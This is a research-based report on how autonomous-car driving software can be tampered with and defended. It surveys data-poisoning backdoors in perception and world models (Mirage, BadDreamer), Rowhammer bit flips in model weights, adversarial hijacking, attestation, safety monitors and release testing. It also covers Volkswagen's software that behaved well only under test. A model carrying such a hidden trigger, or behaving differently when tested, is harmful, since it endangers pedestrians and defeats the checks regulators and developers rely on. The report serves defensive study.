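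Attacks that altered the steering commands or projected false lane lines onto the floor changed the steering sharply with little extra computing. Delaying the system or flooding it with data cut the frame rate but barely affected the steering. Another attack, which repeatedly recalculated a distortion for the camera image, disturbed the steering and added a heavy computing load.

The vehicles had one camera each, moved at 1 to 2 metres a second and encountered no pedestrians. These measures would be less useful against a program that only made a car less careful around people, since the steering could look normal until someone stepped into the road. Computing load might not reveal it either, since RoboTack used only about 4% more of the graphics processor's capacity.

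### Proving which software is running

Remote attestation lets a company's server ask a car to prove which software it has loaded. As each program loads, a security chip in the car adds the program's hash to a running record:

new record = hash(old record, hash of the next program)

No program can reset this record until the computer restarts, so malicious software can't erase the evidence that it was loaded. To check the record, the server sends the car a random number. The chip signs that number together with the record, using a private key that should never leave the chip. The server compares the record with the one the approved release should produce. Because the number is new each time, an intruder can't reuse an old reply.

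A robotaxi company could keep a car off the road until it passed this test. Attestation would add a check outside the car, which would help if an intruder had got past secure start-up. But like secure start-up, it may miss a later change in memory, and it would accept an official release that an insider had tampered with. It would also miss RoboTack if it ran on a device attached to the camera cable, one of the options its creators describe, because the driving computer's own software would be unchanged.

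Attestation also depends on the key staying secret. The Berlin researchers who attacked Tesla's Autopilot computer extracted the key it used to identify itself to the company's servers. If a car used a key like that for attestation, anyone who stole it could sign false answers.

Repeating the check while the car drives would help detect later changes. Tsai and Hariri tested a local version, which needs no server, on a one-tenth-scale car and in a matching simulator. Their program regularly hashed the model weights, settings and driving scripts and compared the hashes with approved values. If it found a difference, it switched to a backup copy.

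In one test with the physical car, the researchers changed a setting ten seconds into the drive so that the car no longer stopped at a stop sign. With the protection running, the car restored the correct setting and stopped. Missions succeeded in 27 of 30 runs with the protection and in none without it. Traffic violations fell from 16.7 to 5.6 per kilometre. The system could detect an attack and recover in less than 0.2 seconds.

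The result is promising, but with only 30 runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. The protected car also did worse at higher speeds. At 1.75 metres a second, which the researchers treat as equivalent to 63 km/h in a full-sized car, it avoided the pedestrian in only one of five tests. They suggest checking the files at a different interval, since a faster car has less time to recover.

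An intruder with full control of the driving computer could also change the checker and the approved hashes, unless they were kept in hardware that the main software couldn't alter. The backup needs the same protection.

### A separate system that can brake

*Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that an authenticated and encrypted command can still be dangerous if the data behind it were corrupt. It therefore recommends checking commands close to the machine that carries them out. In a car, a safety monitor can do this.

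The simplest monitors enforce fixed limits. According to *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2022), OpenPilot limits acceleration to 2 m/s² and braking to 3.5 m/s², and the driver can override its steering with a light turn of the wheel. These limits stop the car from moving too suddenly for the driver to correct. But they do little to protect pedestrians, because a command to keep driving towards someone at the same speed is well within the limits.

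To protect pedestrians, a monitor has to know when to brake. One common measure is the time to collision:

time to collision = distance ÷ closing speed

If a car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and someone is standing 20 metres ahead, the time to collision is 2 seconds.

*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated braking system based on this measure, though it was used to avoid other vehicles. The system applies 90% of full braking when the time to collision, in seconds, falls below the car's speed in metres per second divided by 3.8. Braking rises to 95% below speed ÷ 5.8 and to 100% below speed ÷ 9.8. At 10 m/s, the three thresholds are about 2.6, 1.7 and 1.0 seconds, so the car in the example would already be braking.

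If the brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond and then slow the car at 7 m/s², the car needs about 12 metres to stop. Even if the monitor first detected the person at 20 metres, the car would stop with about 8 metres to spare. The calculation is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly, and it doesn't depend on how the planner weighs the pedestrian's safety against lost time.

### How a monitor can fail with the main system

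The monitor's calculation depends on an accurate measurement of distance. Chen and colleagues tested emergency braking with the compromised perception data and with data from an independent source, and concluded that independent sensors were critical.

One of the errors they introduced added 15 metres to the measured distance. In the example above, the monitor would calculate a time to collision of 3.5 seconds instead of 2 and would not brake yet. It would start braking when the person was only about 11 metres away, and the car would hit them at roughly 12 km/h. With an error of 30 metres, the calculated time could never fall below 3 seconds, so the monitor would never brake.

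A shared model causes the same problem. If the monitor uses the main system's neural network to recognise people, a backdoor in the network or any change to its weights affects both. A monitor with separate code may still take its list of objects from the main software. It would then approve a path through a pedestrian missing from that list.

A monitor with its own sensors and code can still be vulnerable through its updates if it shares a signing key, build server or approval team with the main software. Keeping these separate, or buying the monitor from another supplier, would make it harder to weaken both systems at once.

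A short calculation shows how much independence is worth. Suppose the main system fails to react to one pedestrian in 10,000, and the monitor misses one in 100. If their failures are unrelated, both will fail for one pedestrian in a million. But if 20% of the main system's failures also disable the monitor, the chance that both fail is

1/10,000 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 1/48,000

which is about 21 times as high. A deliberate attack could be worse still, because an attacker would look for the part that the two systems share.

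Full independence has drawbacks. Extra sensors are expensive, and two systems that can both brake need a rule for settling disagreements. Uber's test cars had no such rule. Chen and colleagues note that some vehicles still disable emergency braking when a driver-assistance system is active.

An independent monitor can't replace all the caution that a tampered planner might lose. Suppose a child runs into the road 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s. Even if the monitor reacts perfectly, the car needs 12 metres to stop and will hit the child at about 20 km/h. A careful planner might have slowed the car to 5 m/s after detecting children beside the road, and the car could then have stopped in a little over 4 metres.

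## Driving models altered in training or in memory

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, so someone can make a car more dangerous to people without changing its program code. They can tamper with the data the network learns from, or flip bits of its weights while they are in the computer's memory. Researchers have used altered training data to make a lidar detector classify pedestrians as cars and to make a video-predicting model erase a rider, but they tested both on recorded street scenes. Attacks on memory have worked on desktop and workstation computers, but none of the studies described here used a real car's driving computer.

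### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Let f be a model trained on clean data and f* the altered model. Let x be an ordinary input and T(x) the same input with the trigger added. For ordinary inputs, the attacker wants

f*(x) ≈ f(x)

and for inputs with the trigger

f*(T(x)) = y

where y is an output the attacker has chosen. For example, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, describe a sign reader that recognises speed limits correctly until the trigger appears, and then reads every sign as a stop sign. In a pedestrian detector, y might be an empty road.

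A backdoor that works every time may leave the test score unchanged if the trigger never appears in a company's test recordings. Researchers therefore report both accuracy on ordinary inputs and the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output, y. The success rate is hard to interpret without the same figure for an unaltered model, because a large or strange trigger may confuse that model too.

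*MIRAGE* (Parsons and Li, 2026) traces the history of this kind of attack. Early work such as BadNets targeted image classifiers. The attacker added a trigger to some training images and mislabeled them, so the network learned to associate the trigger with the wrong label. In 2022, BadDet extended this to object detectors, making them report objects that weren't there, mislabel objects or miss them entirely. Zhang and colleagues attacked a lidar detector the same year.

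All of these methods rely on wrong labels, and a reviewer who sees a pedestrian labelled as a car can spot the problem. A clean-label attack alters the recordings but leaves every label correct.

### Mirage and the lost pedestrians

Mirage is a clean-label attack on lidar detectors. Parsons and Li added a clump of extra lidar points to one car in each of 16 training frames, out of 3,260 (0.5%), from KITTI, a public set of street recordings. They then trained PointPillars, a widely used detector, further on the altered data to teach it that the clump indicated a car.

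In the test, they placed the clump on pedestrians and cyclists, using about 100 frames for each. They also trained and tested a second version with a random clump of the same size, to see how much the computed arrangement of points mattered.

| Clump placed on | Arrangement of points | Replaced by a car | Vanished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | Computed | 63% | 37% |
| Pedestrians | Random | 29% | 71% |
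| Cyclists | Computed | 83% | 15% |
| Cyclists | Random | 55% | 45% |

With the computed clump, the detector labelled an average of 73% of people as cars and missed another 26%, for a total of 99%. With the random clump, it mislabelled or missed all of them. Parsons and Li report no test of the clump on an unaltered detector, which might also fail to recognise a person inside a dense cloud of points wider than the person. The 99% figure is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor. The increase in people labelled as cars, from 42% with the random clump to 73% with the computed one, is better evidence that the arrangement of the points matters.

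Even that result depends on counting very uncertain detections. On another detector, SECOND, with 10% of frames altered and a confidence threshold of 0.1, the random clump produced more false cars than the computed one (56.5% against 47.5%). At a threshold of 0.5, the computed clump produced more (25.5% against 8%).

The altered PointPillars also scored worse on ordinary scenes, falling from 63.6 to 57.5 out of 100. Parsons and Li attribute most of this drop to the extra training, since the version with the random clump fell even further. They don't report a run with extra training on clean data alone, which would have settled the question. A company that saw its detector lose six points between versions would have good reason to hold back the release, whatever the cause.

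A pedestrian mislabelled as a car is still an obstacle, so the planner may avoid them. But it could put them in danger by predicting that they will move like a car, much as Uber's software did with the woman in Tempe. If the software doesn't detect the pedestrian at all, the planner has no obstacle to avoid.

An attacker would have to get the altered frames into the training data. Parsons and Li suggest leaving a physical object where data-collection cars will pass, which would require no access to the company. They added the points to the recordings by computer and have not built such an object. For the attack to work, the targeted pedestrian would also have to carry or wear the object.

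The experiment did not include tracking or cameras. Tracking helps with brief detection errors but might help less here, because a trigger that moves with the person could hide them in frame after frame. A camera could help a great deal, as long as the car reacts when either sensor alone detects someone.

That benefit depends on the camera and lidar having separate detectors. Some cars feed data from both into a single network, and poisoned training data could affect everything that network detects. BadFusion, a 2024 attack that Parsons and Li cite, targeted detectors of this kind by putting the trigger in the camera image and leaving the lidar data unchanged.

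### BadDreamer and the erased rider

Some newer driving systems use a world model, a network that predicts how the scene around the car will develop. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked an open-source world model called VaViM, which predicts the next frames of video from a front camera. A second network, VaVAM, uses VaViM's internal representation of the future to plan the car's path.

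The researchers assumed that the attacker could add clips to VaViM's training data but could not change VaVAM's training examples or any software in the car. They took clips from nuScenes, another public set of street recordings, and altered some so that an oncoming delivery rider in yellow appeared in the early frames but not the later ones. VaViM learned to predict an empty road when earlier frames showed such a rider. The frames it learned to predict were genuine recordings, so its predictions looked normal.

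The table shows the results when the rider was visible in all four frames the model received. A path counted as unsafe if it continued ahead when the car should have slowed or given way.

| Training clips altered | Rider erased | Unsafe path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

These results are stronger evidence of a backdoor than Mirage's because they include a model trained on clean data. They also show a prediction error carrying through to the planned path, even though VaVAM had learned only from unaltered examples. In ordinary performance, the altered models scored slightly better than the clean one on both image quality and planned paths, so a developer who checked only those scores would have found nothing wrong.

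The backdoor also had effects beyond its trigger. The model with 5% altered clips erased a rider in blue 34% of the time and a yellow bicycle 40% of the time. Shuai and colleagues don't report how often the clean model erased these, but the clean model erased the yellow rider only 19% of the time. If it treats all riders about equally, a test with many ordinary cyclists could reveal a problem even if the testers had never seen the trigger.

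The size of the test is unclear. An appendix lists 28 validation clips for the 5% model, but none of its three main percentages corresponds to a whole number of clips out of 28. If the model erased the rider in 26 of 28 clips, the true rate could be anywhere from about 76% to 99%.

No car drove the planned paths, even in simulation. A moving car would receive new images as the rider came closer, and the model might recover. When the researchers included clips that showed the rider in only some of the four frames, the erasure rate fell to 78%. The system had one camera and no lidar or separate tracker to check its predictions against.

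### Closer to a real road

The closest thing to a road test of a driving backdoor concerns lane markings. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from the carmaker Changan, altered 10% of the training images for several lane detectors so that an everyday roadside object would make the detector lose the lanes or put them in the wrong place. The attacker needed access to the original training data and had to know which model the victim would use.

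On recorded scenes, the attack shifted the lanes about 74% of the time for one detector, LaneATT, whose ordinary accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The researchers then photographed real objects on four closed roads, by day and by night. On 100 of these images, the attack's success rate was 57%. A real trigger can therefore activate a backdoor under varied lighting, though less reliably than a digital one. The study did not test the detector in a moving car, and it did not cover pedestrians.

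An attacker can also redirect a car without altering its driving model. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used the CARLA simulator to test an attack in which a car with a screen on its back drove ahead of the victim car. The screen displayed computed patterns that made the victim turn left or right, and the attacking car changed the pattern according to how the victim responded. The attack led the victim to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes with each of two driving models, SimLingo and TCP, both of which relied mainly on a camera.

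Across the two models, the attack succeeded on 25 of 26 routes with one intersection but on 20 of 26 longer routes with three. The team also tried it indoors on a small model car, with a phone as the screen. The experiments tested whether the attack could lead a car off its route, not how the car treated pedestrians.

The hijacker needs no access to the victim's software or training data, though it helps to know the model. Checks on the model's origin or weights would not detect the attack, because the model is genuine. But the hijacker has to stay in front of one car for the whole journey. A backdoor is harder to install, but every car that receives the altered model will have it.

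### Bought data, hired labellers and downloaded models

Few companies make every part of a driving model themselves. Shuai and colleagues note that developers often adapt world models using outside driving recordings, openly published models or other companies' training services. The supplier of any of these could introduce a backdoor, deliberately or because someone had broken into its systems.

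A company that sells driving data may control both the recordings and the labels. A labelling firm usually returns only labels, so it can mark a pedestrian wrongly but can't add anything to the scene. Parsons and Li argue that wrong labels are a poor method of attack, because buyers review the labels they receive, and carmakers that label their own data control the process tightly. Parsons and Li may be too optimistic about insiders, since an engineer who can edit the training data may also be able to edit the labels.

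Random checks work well against wrong labels. Suppose 0.5% of frames contain one and a reviewer checks 500 frames. The chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − 0.995^500 ≈ 92%

and the reviewer would probably recognise the mistake. The same sample would be just as likely to include a frame altered as in Mirage, but there the reviewer would see a car with the label "car" and pass it.

A large dataset may offer some protection. In Mirage, 0.5% of the frames was 16, but in a set of a million it would be 5,000. An intruder with access to the data store could alter that many automatically, while someone leaving objects at the roadside would find it much harder. That difficulty would not apply if a small number of frames were enough regardless of the total, which Mirage did not test.

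Downloaded models are a further risk because developers rarely train a large network from scratch. Parsons and Li started from a published version of PointPillars, and Shuai and colleagues started from the released VaViM model. Both starting models were clean, but a supplier could publish one that already contained a backdoor, and a valid signature on the file would not reveal it.

Further training on clean data may not remove the backdoor. Liao and colleagues gave their altered LaneATT another 50 passes through clean data, and the attack's success rate fell only from 74% to 64%. A carmaker that adapts a downloaded model to its own streets could therefore pass on a backdoor without knowing it. Liao and colleagues also tried pruning, which removes parts of a network to try to remove the backdoor. Removing 400 of the 512 units in one layer cut the success rate to 16%, but ordinary accuracy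 fell from 74% to 21%, which made the detector useless.

### How a memory bit can flip

Weights can also change after training. When a driving computer starts, it copies the model from storage into working memory, which holds each bit as a small electric charge in a cell. If a program reads one row of cells very rapidly, charge can leak from the rows beside it until a bit flips from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. This effect, called Rowhammer, can let a program change data it has no permission to write. The memory renews every charge within a few hundredths of a second, so a flip has to happen between renewals.

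The damage depends on which bit flips. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number, in which one bit gives the sign, five give an exponent E and ten give a fraction M. For most values,

weight = ±2^(E − 15) × (1 + M/1024)

A weight of 0.5 has E = 14 and M = 0. Flipping the lowest bit of M changes the weight to about 0.5005, which hardly matters. Flipping the highest bit of E raises E from 14 to 30 and the weight to 32,768, which can outweigh everything else the network computes.

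Some models instead store their weights as 8-bit whole numbers, which limits how much one bit flip can change a weight. *DeepHammer* (2020) reported that damaging such a model required several precise flips. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* later presented a backdoor that needs only one flip, so the 8-bit format does not guarantee safety.

### Breaking a model or giving it a backdoor

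In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed the first Rowhammer bit flips in the memory of a separate graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most large neural networks. They produced eight flips on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation model, and used some of them against five image classifiers. One flip in the highest exponent bit cut one classifier's accuracy from 80% to less than 0.5%. Flips in the fraction bits had almost no effect.

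The damage was general, so a car with such a model would fail to recognise vehicles and lanes as well as pedestrians. It could crash within seconds, but a driver or safety monitor would have a good chance of noticing the fault.

The attacker had to run a program on the same graphics processor as the victim, with memory error correction switched off, and have some control over where the victim's model weights went in memory. The team made 50 attempts per model, which took about half an hour, though on average eight were enough to destroy almost all accuracy. They found no bit flips on two other NVIDIA processors, the A100 and the RTX 3080. The classifiers worked on single photographs, so the test did not involve tracking or other sensors.

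OneFlip, an attack that Li, Meng and colleagues describe in a 2025 paper, instead makes a targeted change, flipping one bit in a model with 32-bit weights to create a backdoor. The changed weight has little effect on normal images but a decisive effect when the backdoor's trigger is present. Across four sets of images, including German traffic signs, they report an average success rate of 99.6% and an average loss of 0.06% in ordinary accuracy. A change like this could lower the priority a car gives pedestrians while leaving its normal driving intact.

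The attacker's program has to run on the same computer as the model, and the attacker needs a copy of the weights to choose which bit to flip. The researchers demonstrated the attack on DDR3, an old type of memory. The models they tested classified whole images and did not locate people in street scenes, so the figures don't show what one flip could do to a pedestrian detector. The tests also did not include tracking or a second sensor.

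Earlier work had needed more bit flips. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, described the first backdoor installed this way on real hardware, and criticised previous studies for simulating the flips in software. *ROBBIN* (2026) argues that the later hardware attacks are unreliable too. Each memory chip has its own weak cells, and hammering a row may also flip unintended bits. One unwanted flip in an exponent could wreck the model and expose the attack. According to *ROBBIN*, published success rates typically reflect one favourable result on one device.

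### From desktop computers to cars

*BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) fits its backdoor to the weak memory cells of one computer. The test used an Intel desktop chip whose main processor and graphics processor share memory. A program on the main processor altered the weights that the graphics processor was about to use. Across six combinations of model and number format, the backdoor worked on 88.9% of triggered images, and accuracy on ordinary images averaged 86.3%.

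Like the Intel chip, many driving computers have several processors sharing one memory, so the chip is closer to a car's computer than a workstation with a separate graphics card is. But it dates from about 2017, and the models were again image classifiers. The attacker also had to know the model, study the computer's memory in advance and pause the victim's program twice at exact moments.

Research on driving and robot models has so far simulated bit flips. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* (2026) describes how to find the most damaging pairs of bits in a driver-assistance system's perception model, and the worst moments to flip them. It tests the altered model in a driving simulator, where each error affects what the car does next. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies networks that turn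 images and instructions into movements. For designs that output an action directly, it considers attacks of one to five flips, a number that earlier hardware attacks have achieved. Attacks on another design use roughly 100 to 300 flips, which the study does not claim anyone could produce in practice.

An attacker would also need a way to run a program on the driving computer. In a data centre, strangers can rent time on the same graphics processor, but a driving computer should run only software the carmaker has approved. An attacker with full control of the computer would not need Rowhammer, because they could overwrite the weights directly.

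Flipping bits would be most useful to an intruder who had got into a minor program with few privileges. This may matter more as carmakers move to central computers that run many of a car's functions. If an entertainment app shared memory chips with the pedestrian detector, a flaw in the app could let the intruder alter the detector's weights, even if the operating system kept the two programs apart.

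### Matching defences to attacks

Poisoned data and flipped bits need different defences because they do their damage at different times. Reloading the weights from verified storage undoes a bit flip, but it doesn't remove a backdoor learned from poisoned data, because the backdoor is part of the stored weights.

| Defence | Attack it answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Records of each recording's origin, with a hash | Changes to recordings after collection | A trigger that was really at the roadside |
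| A second firm relabelling a sample | Wrong labels from the first firm | Altered recordings with correct labels |
| Training without downloaded models | A backdoor in someone else's model | Poison in the company's own data |
| Memory error correction | Single flipped bits | Several flips close together |
| Repeated checks of the weights in memory | Any change after loading | Weights already altered in training |

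Records of origin, or data provenance, should show which car made a recording, when, and who has handled the file since. If the company computes a hash at collection, it can detect a later change to even one lidar point. If a supplier turns out to be dishonest, the company can also use the records to find every model that learned from the supplier's data and train replacements without it. But these records would not expose tampering that relied on a real object recorded by a data-collection car, because the file would be genuine and its hash would match.

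Memory error correction stores extra check bits with each block of data. The common version can repair one wrong bit in a block and detect two, but with three it may miss the error or introduce another. NVIDIA recommends error correction as a defense against Rowhammer. The GPUHammer team reported that on the A6000 it took up about 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. It would have stopped the team's attack, which flipped only isolated bits.

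A later attack got past error correction. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation processors, compared with 16 in GPUHammer. With so many flips, some fell in the same block. Across the four processors, they found 387 double flips, which error correction could detect but not repair, and two triple flips, which it could miss. They also used flips to gain full control of a computer while error correction was on.

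With error correction on, the A6000 suffered a double flip about once an hour. Error correction detected these flips, but each one made the processor unusable until someone reset it. In a moving car, this could disable the software that detects people, so the car would need a second computer that could stop it safely. None of these processors was an automotive model, and a car's memory might resist the attack better or worse.

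Repeatedly comparing a hash or checksum of the weights in memory with the approved value would catch flips that error correction missed. Tsai and Hariri did this on their small car. The main limit is speed. If the computer can spare enough capacity to check 1 gigabyte a second, a flip in a 2-gigabyte model could go unnoticed for two seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres. More frequent checks of the layers that matter most for detecting people would shorten the delay. The check also has to read the same copy of the weights that the network is using, because another copy could be intact while that one is altered.

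A checksum can't reveal poisoned training, because the approved value was computed from the already altered weights. A company has to find the backdoor by testing the finished model or look for the trigger in its data. Parsons and Li considered two defences but tested neither. The first was to search lidar recordings for unusually bright, compact clusters of points, but they expected too many false alarms because ordinary road signs produce such clusters too. The second was to filter out suspicious points while the car drives. Distant pedestrians and cyclists may appear as only a few lidar points, so a filter strict enough to remove a trigger could also remove those people.

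## Testing driving software before release

Before releasing a new version, a developer judges from its behaviour in tests whether it is safe enough to ship. These tests should catch a general loss of caution around pedestrians, because many test scenes include them. They are much less likely to catch behaviour that appears only under a rare condition. Tools that inspect the model itself find some backdoors and miss others, and a mathematical proof shows that no practical test can find every backdoor.

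### From recorded drives to the test track

For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine people who develop or test driving software, each at a different company. None described a fixed sequence of tests, but most of the companies moved from pure simulation towards complete cars on real roads, and returned to earlier stages as the software changed.

Replay feeds sensor data from past drives to the new version of the software. It works well for testing perception, because engineers can label where the pedestrians were and count how many the software missed. It works less well for testing the planner, because the recording stays the same whatever the planner does. If the new version brakes earlier than the original car did, the next images still show the view from a car that hadn't braked yet. Developers therefore rebuild recorded scenes in a simulator, where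 the car's actions change what happens next.

Simulation also lets developers repeat dangerous situations thousands of times without risk to anyone. Waymo says its software has driven billions of simulated miles, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Showers Us With More Information On Driving Simulation* (2026). But Song's interviewees said that shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour are hard to reproduce realistically, so a simulator good enough to test a planner may be a poor test of perception.

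On a closed track, testers drive a real car at a pedestrian dummy to test the sensors, the computing delay and the brakes together. Each run takes time, so they do only a few. If a car avoids the dummy in all ten runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

Companies also have to test the version that will ship. One engineer told Song and colleagues that a model can behave differently after it is converted and compressed to run on the car's computer. A company that tests only the original model would miss any change introduced at that step, whether accidental or deliberate.

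Small changes are easier to detect when engineers test the new and old versions on the same scenes. Suppose the old version fails in 100 of 10,000 pedestrian scenes and the new one fails in 130. If the two versions were tested on different sets of scenes, a gap that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. With the same scenes, engineers can look only at those where the results differ. If the new version fails in 50 scenes that the old one passed and passes 20 that the old one failed, a split that uneven would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 comparisons.

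### How Waymo approves a release

In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) describe the twelve criteria that their employer, Waymo, applies to each release. Several directly concern pedestrians.

Waymo tests how well its software avoids collisions in conflicts that other road users start, and compares the results with a reference, such as a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver. The software scores lower if it crashes where the reference would not, or crashes harder. Each group of scenarios has its own passing score, and some groups cover conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo also predicts collisions per million miles, compares that rate with a human benchmark and checks whether the rate has worsened since earlier releases. A separate review gathers notable events involving pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists.

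Another criterion penalizes a release for needless stops and slowing. Someone who raised the detection threshold for pedestrians might therefore improve this score while worsening others, so reviewers need to see the scores side by side.

The cybersecurity criterion weighs how easily an attacker could exploit a known weakness against the harm that could follow. This is a judgment about the service's defences, not about whether someone has already altered the model under review.

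At Waymo, the person responsible for each criterion writes a report, a committee of senior managers makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides whether to approve the software. In *Written Testimony* to a US Senate committee, Peña (2026) says the board consists of the chief safety officer (Peña himself), the chief product officer and one of the co-chief executives, and that Waymo issues no software update without this review. If reviewers find the software unready, Waymo delays the change and works on the problems, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). The board can also cap the fleet's mileage, limit the release to certain places and introduce it in stages.

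Favarò and colleagues deliberately leave out the numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell how large a drop in the software's performance around pedestrians would stop a release. They write that no single criterion outranks the rest, though single events have blocked deployments in the past.

Waymo also bases its predictions on data from earlier releases that it considers similar enough to be relevant. Peña testified that Waymo's cars had been in 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers over the same distance. That record is strong evidence about the software that drove those miles, but much weaker evidence about a new version if someone has changed how it responds to people.

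### Safety cases, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One claim might be that the car stops for people who cross outside crosswalks, with simulation results, track tests and road data as evidence. Because the argument is written down, a reviewer can ask which assumptions the claim depends on and whether anyone has checked them.

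UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) is the third edition of UL 4600, a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and lists many things to consider, but does not require a particular design. In the first edition, UL set no pass mark or acceptable level of risk, and no requirements on the ethics of a car's behaviour. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that the company writing the safety case must define "safe" in it.

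Companies that follow UL 4600 audit themselves and obtain an independent assessment, though the assessor may be an employee, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that the standard also requires measurements that show whether the safety argument still holds once the cars are on the road. A company might track how often its cars pass within a metre of a pedestrian and investigate if the rate rises after an update.

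UL 4600 leaves the details of information security to other standards. It calls for a security plan and covers foreseeable misuse and physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor. A company could therefore satisfy much of the standard without showing how it would detect that its model had been altered.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the international standards body's guidance on AI in cars. Developers who follow it build a safety argument for each project's AI components, because the technology varies too much and changes too fast for detailed universal requirements. The guidance covers training data, testing, monitoring on the road, the retraining and re-approval of models, and how far developers can trust the software tools they use to build a model.

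The guidance treats training data as safety-critical. According to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), datasets need version records, traceable requirements and a representative mix of scenes. But the ISO document addresses failures caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults, and none of its clause headings mentions security.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 also assumes someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole car into targets for its AI components. For a pedestrian detector, a target could be a maximum miss rate at each distance. Setting these targets is difficult, and Song's interviewees knew of no generally effective way to decide when a car is "safe enough".

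Outside audits help most when auditors check more than documents. Peña reported that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited Waymo's safety case programme and found that it followed industry standards. This supports confidence in Waymo's method, but it is not the same as an outsider repeating the tests on each release. Peña also asked Congress to require a safety case from every manufacturer of automated driving systems.

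### What a clean test result can rule out

Suppose a fault appears in 1 of every 100,000 scenes, and a company tests its software on 30,000 scenes chosen at random. The chance that the fault never appears is

(1 − 1/100,000)^30,000 ≈ 74%

The company would need about 300,000 scenes for a 95% chance of seeing it once.

The same reasoning explains the 3/n rule, applied earlier to Uber's clean trips. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set that chance to 5%:

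(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For a small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), so np ≈ ln 20 ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

With 30,000 clean scenes, the company can rule out failure rates above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The fault in the example is ten times rarer. The rule also assumes that the scenes are independent and resemble those the cars will meet. Thirty thousand frames from a few drives through one suburb would support a much weaker conclusion.

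Testers can greatly improve their chance of finding a fault by choosing scenes deliberately. Suppose a fault affects only children at night, who appear in 1 of 1,000 scenes, and occurs in 1 of 100 of those. It would then appear in 1 of 100,000 scenes overall. Testers would need about 300,000 random scenes for a 95% chance of finding it, but only about 300 scenes of children at night.

Testers can plan for children and darkness because both are known risks, but a backdoor's trigger could be almost anything. If the trigger never appears in the recorded drives, replaying more of them won't test how the software responds to it. Simulated scenes with unfamiliar clothing, objects and backgrounds can cover more possible triggers, but not all of them. Sometimes a backdoor also changes how the software behaves in ordinary scenes, as BadDreamer's may have done, and ordinary tests might then expose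 it.

Song's interviewees said that rare situations are hard to anticipate and that there is no established way to tell when a set of scenarios covers enough. Two of them said that limited time and resources can determine how much a company tests. Some failures also occur once and cannot be reproduced, so a team under pressure could dismiss the only visible sign of tampering as a glitch.

### The Volkswagen emissions case

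At least one carmaker is known to have sold cars with software that behaved well only under test. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States whose engine software detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

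Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy without looking at the software. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned them to measure diesel emissions on real roads, which they did by putting portable instruments in three cars. In results published in 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it.

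Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator retested them and still found excess emissions. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software, and in 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

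The case shows the value of measurements that the manufacturer doesn't control, taken where the product is used. But a hidden fault in a driving model would be harder to expose this way. The Volkswagen cars polluted on almost every ordinary drive, so a few instrumented trips were enough, whereas a car with a backdoor could drive normally for years until it met the trigger. Testers could also compare the Volkswagen exhaust with a legal limit for nitrogen oxides, but no equivalent figure exists for how cautiously a car must treat a pedestrian.

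An expert with access could read and explain Volkswagen's rule because it was ordinary program code, but a backdoor in a neural network is spread through weights that have no readable meaning. Volkswagen was deceiving regulators, whereas a carmaker may be the victim if an intruder or supplier has altered its model. It would then have good reason to look for the change, and full access to the model.

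A model can also behave differently in tests and on the road when nobody has tampered with it, because simulated images never match real ones exactly. A difference in behavior would therefore be a reason to investigate, not proof of tampering.

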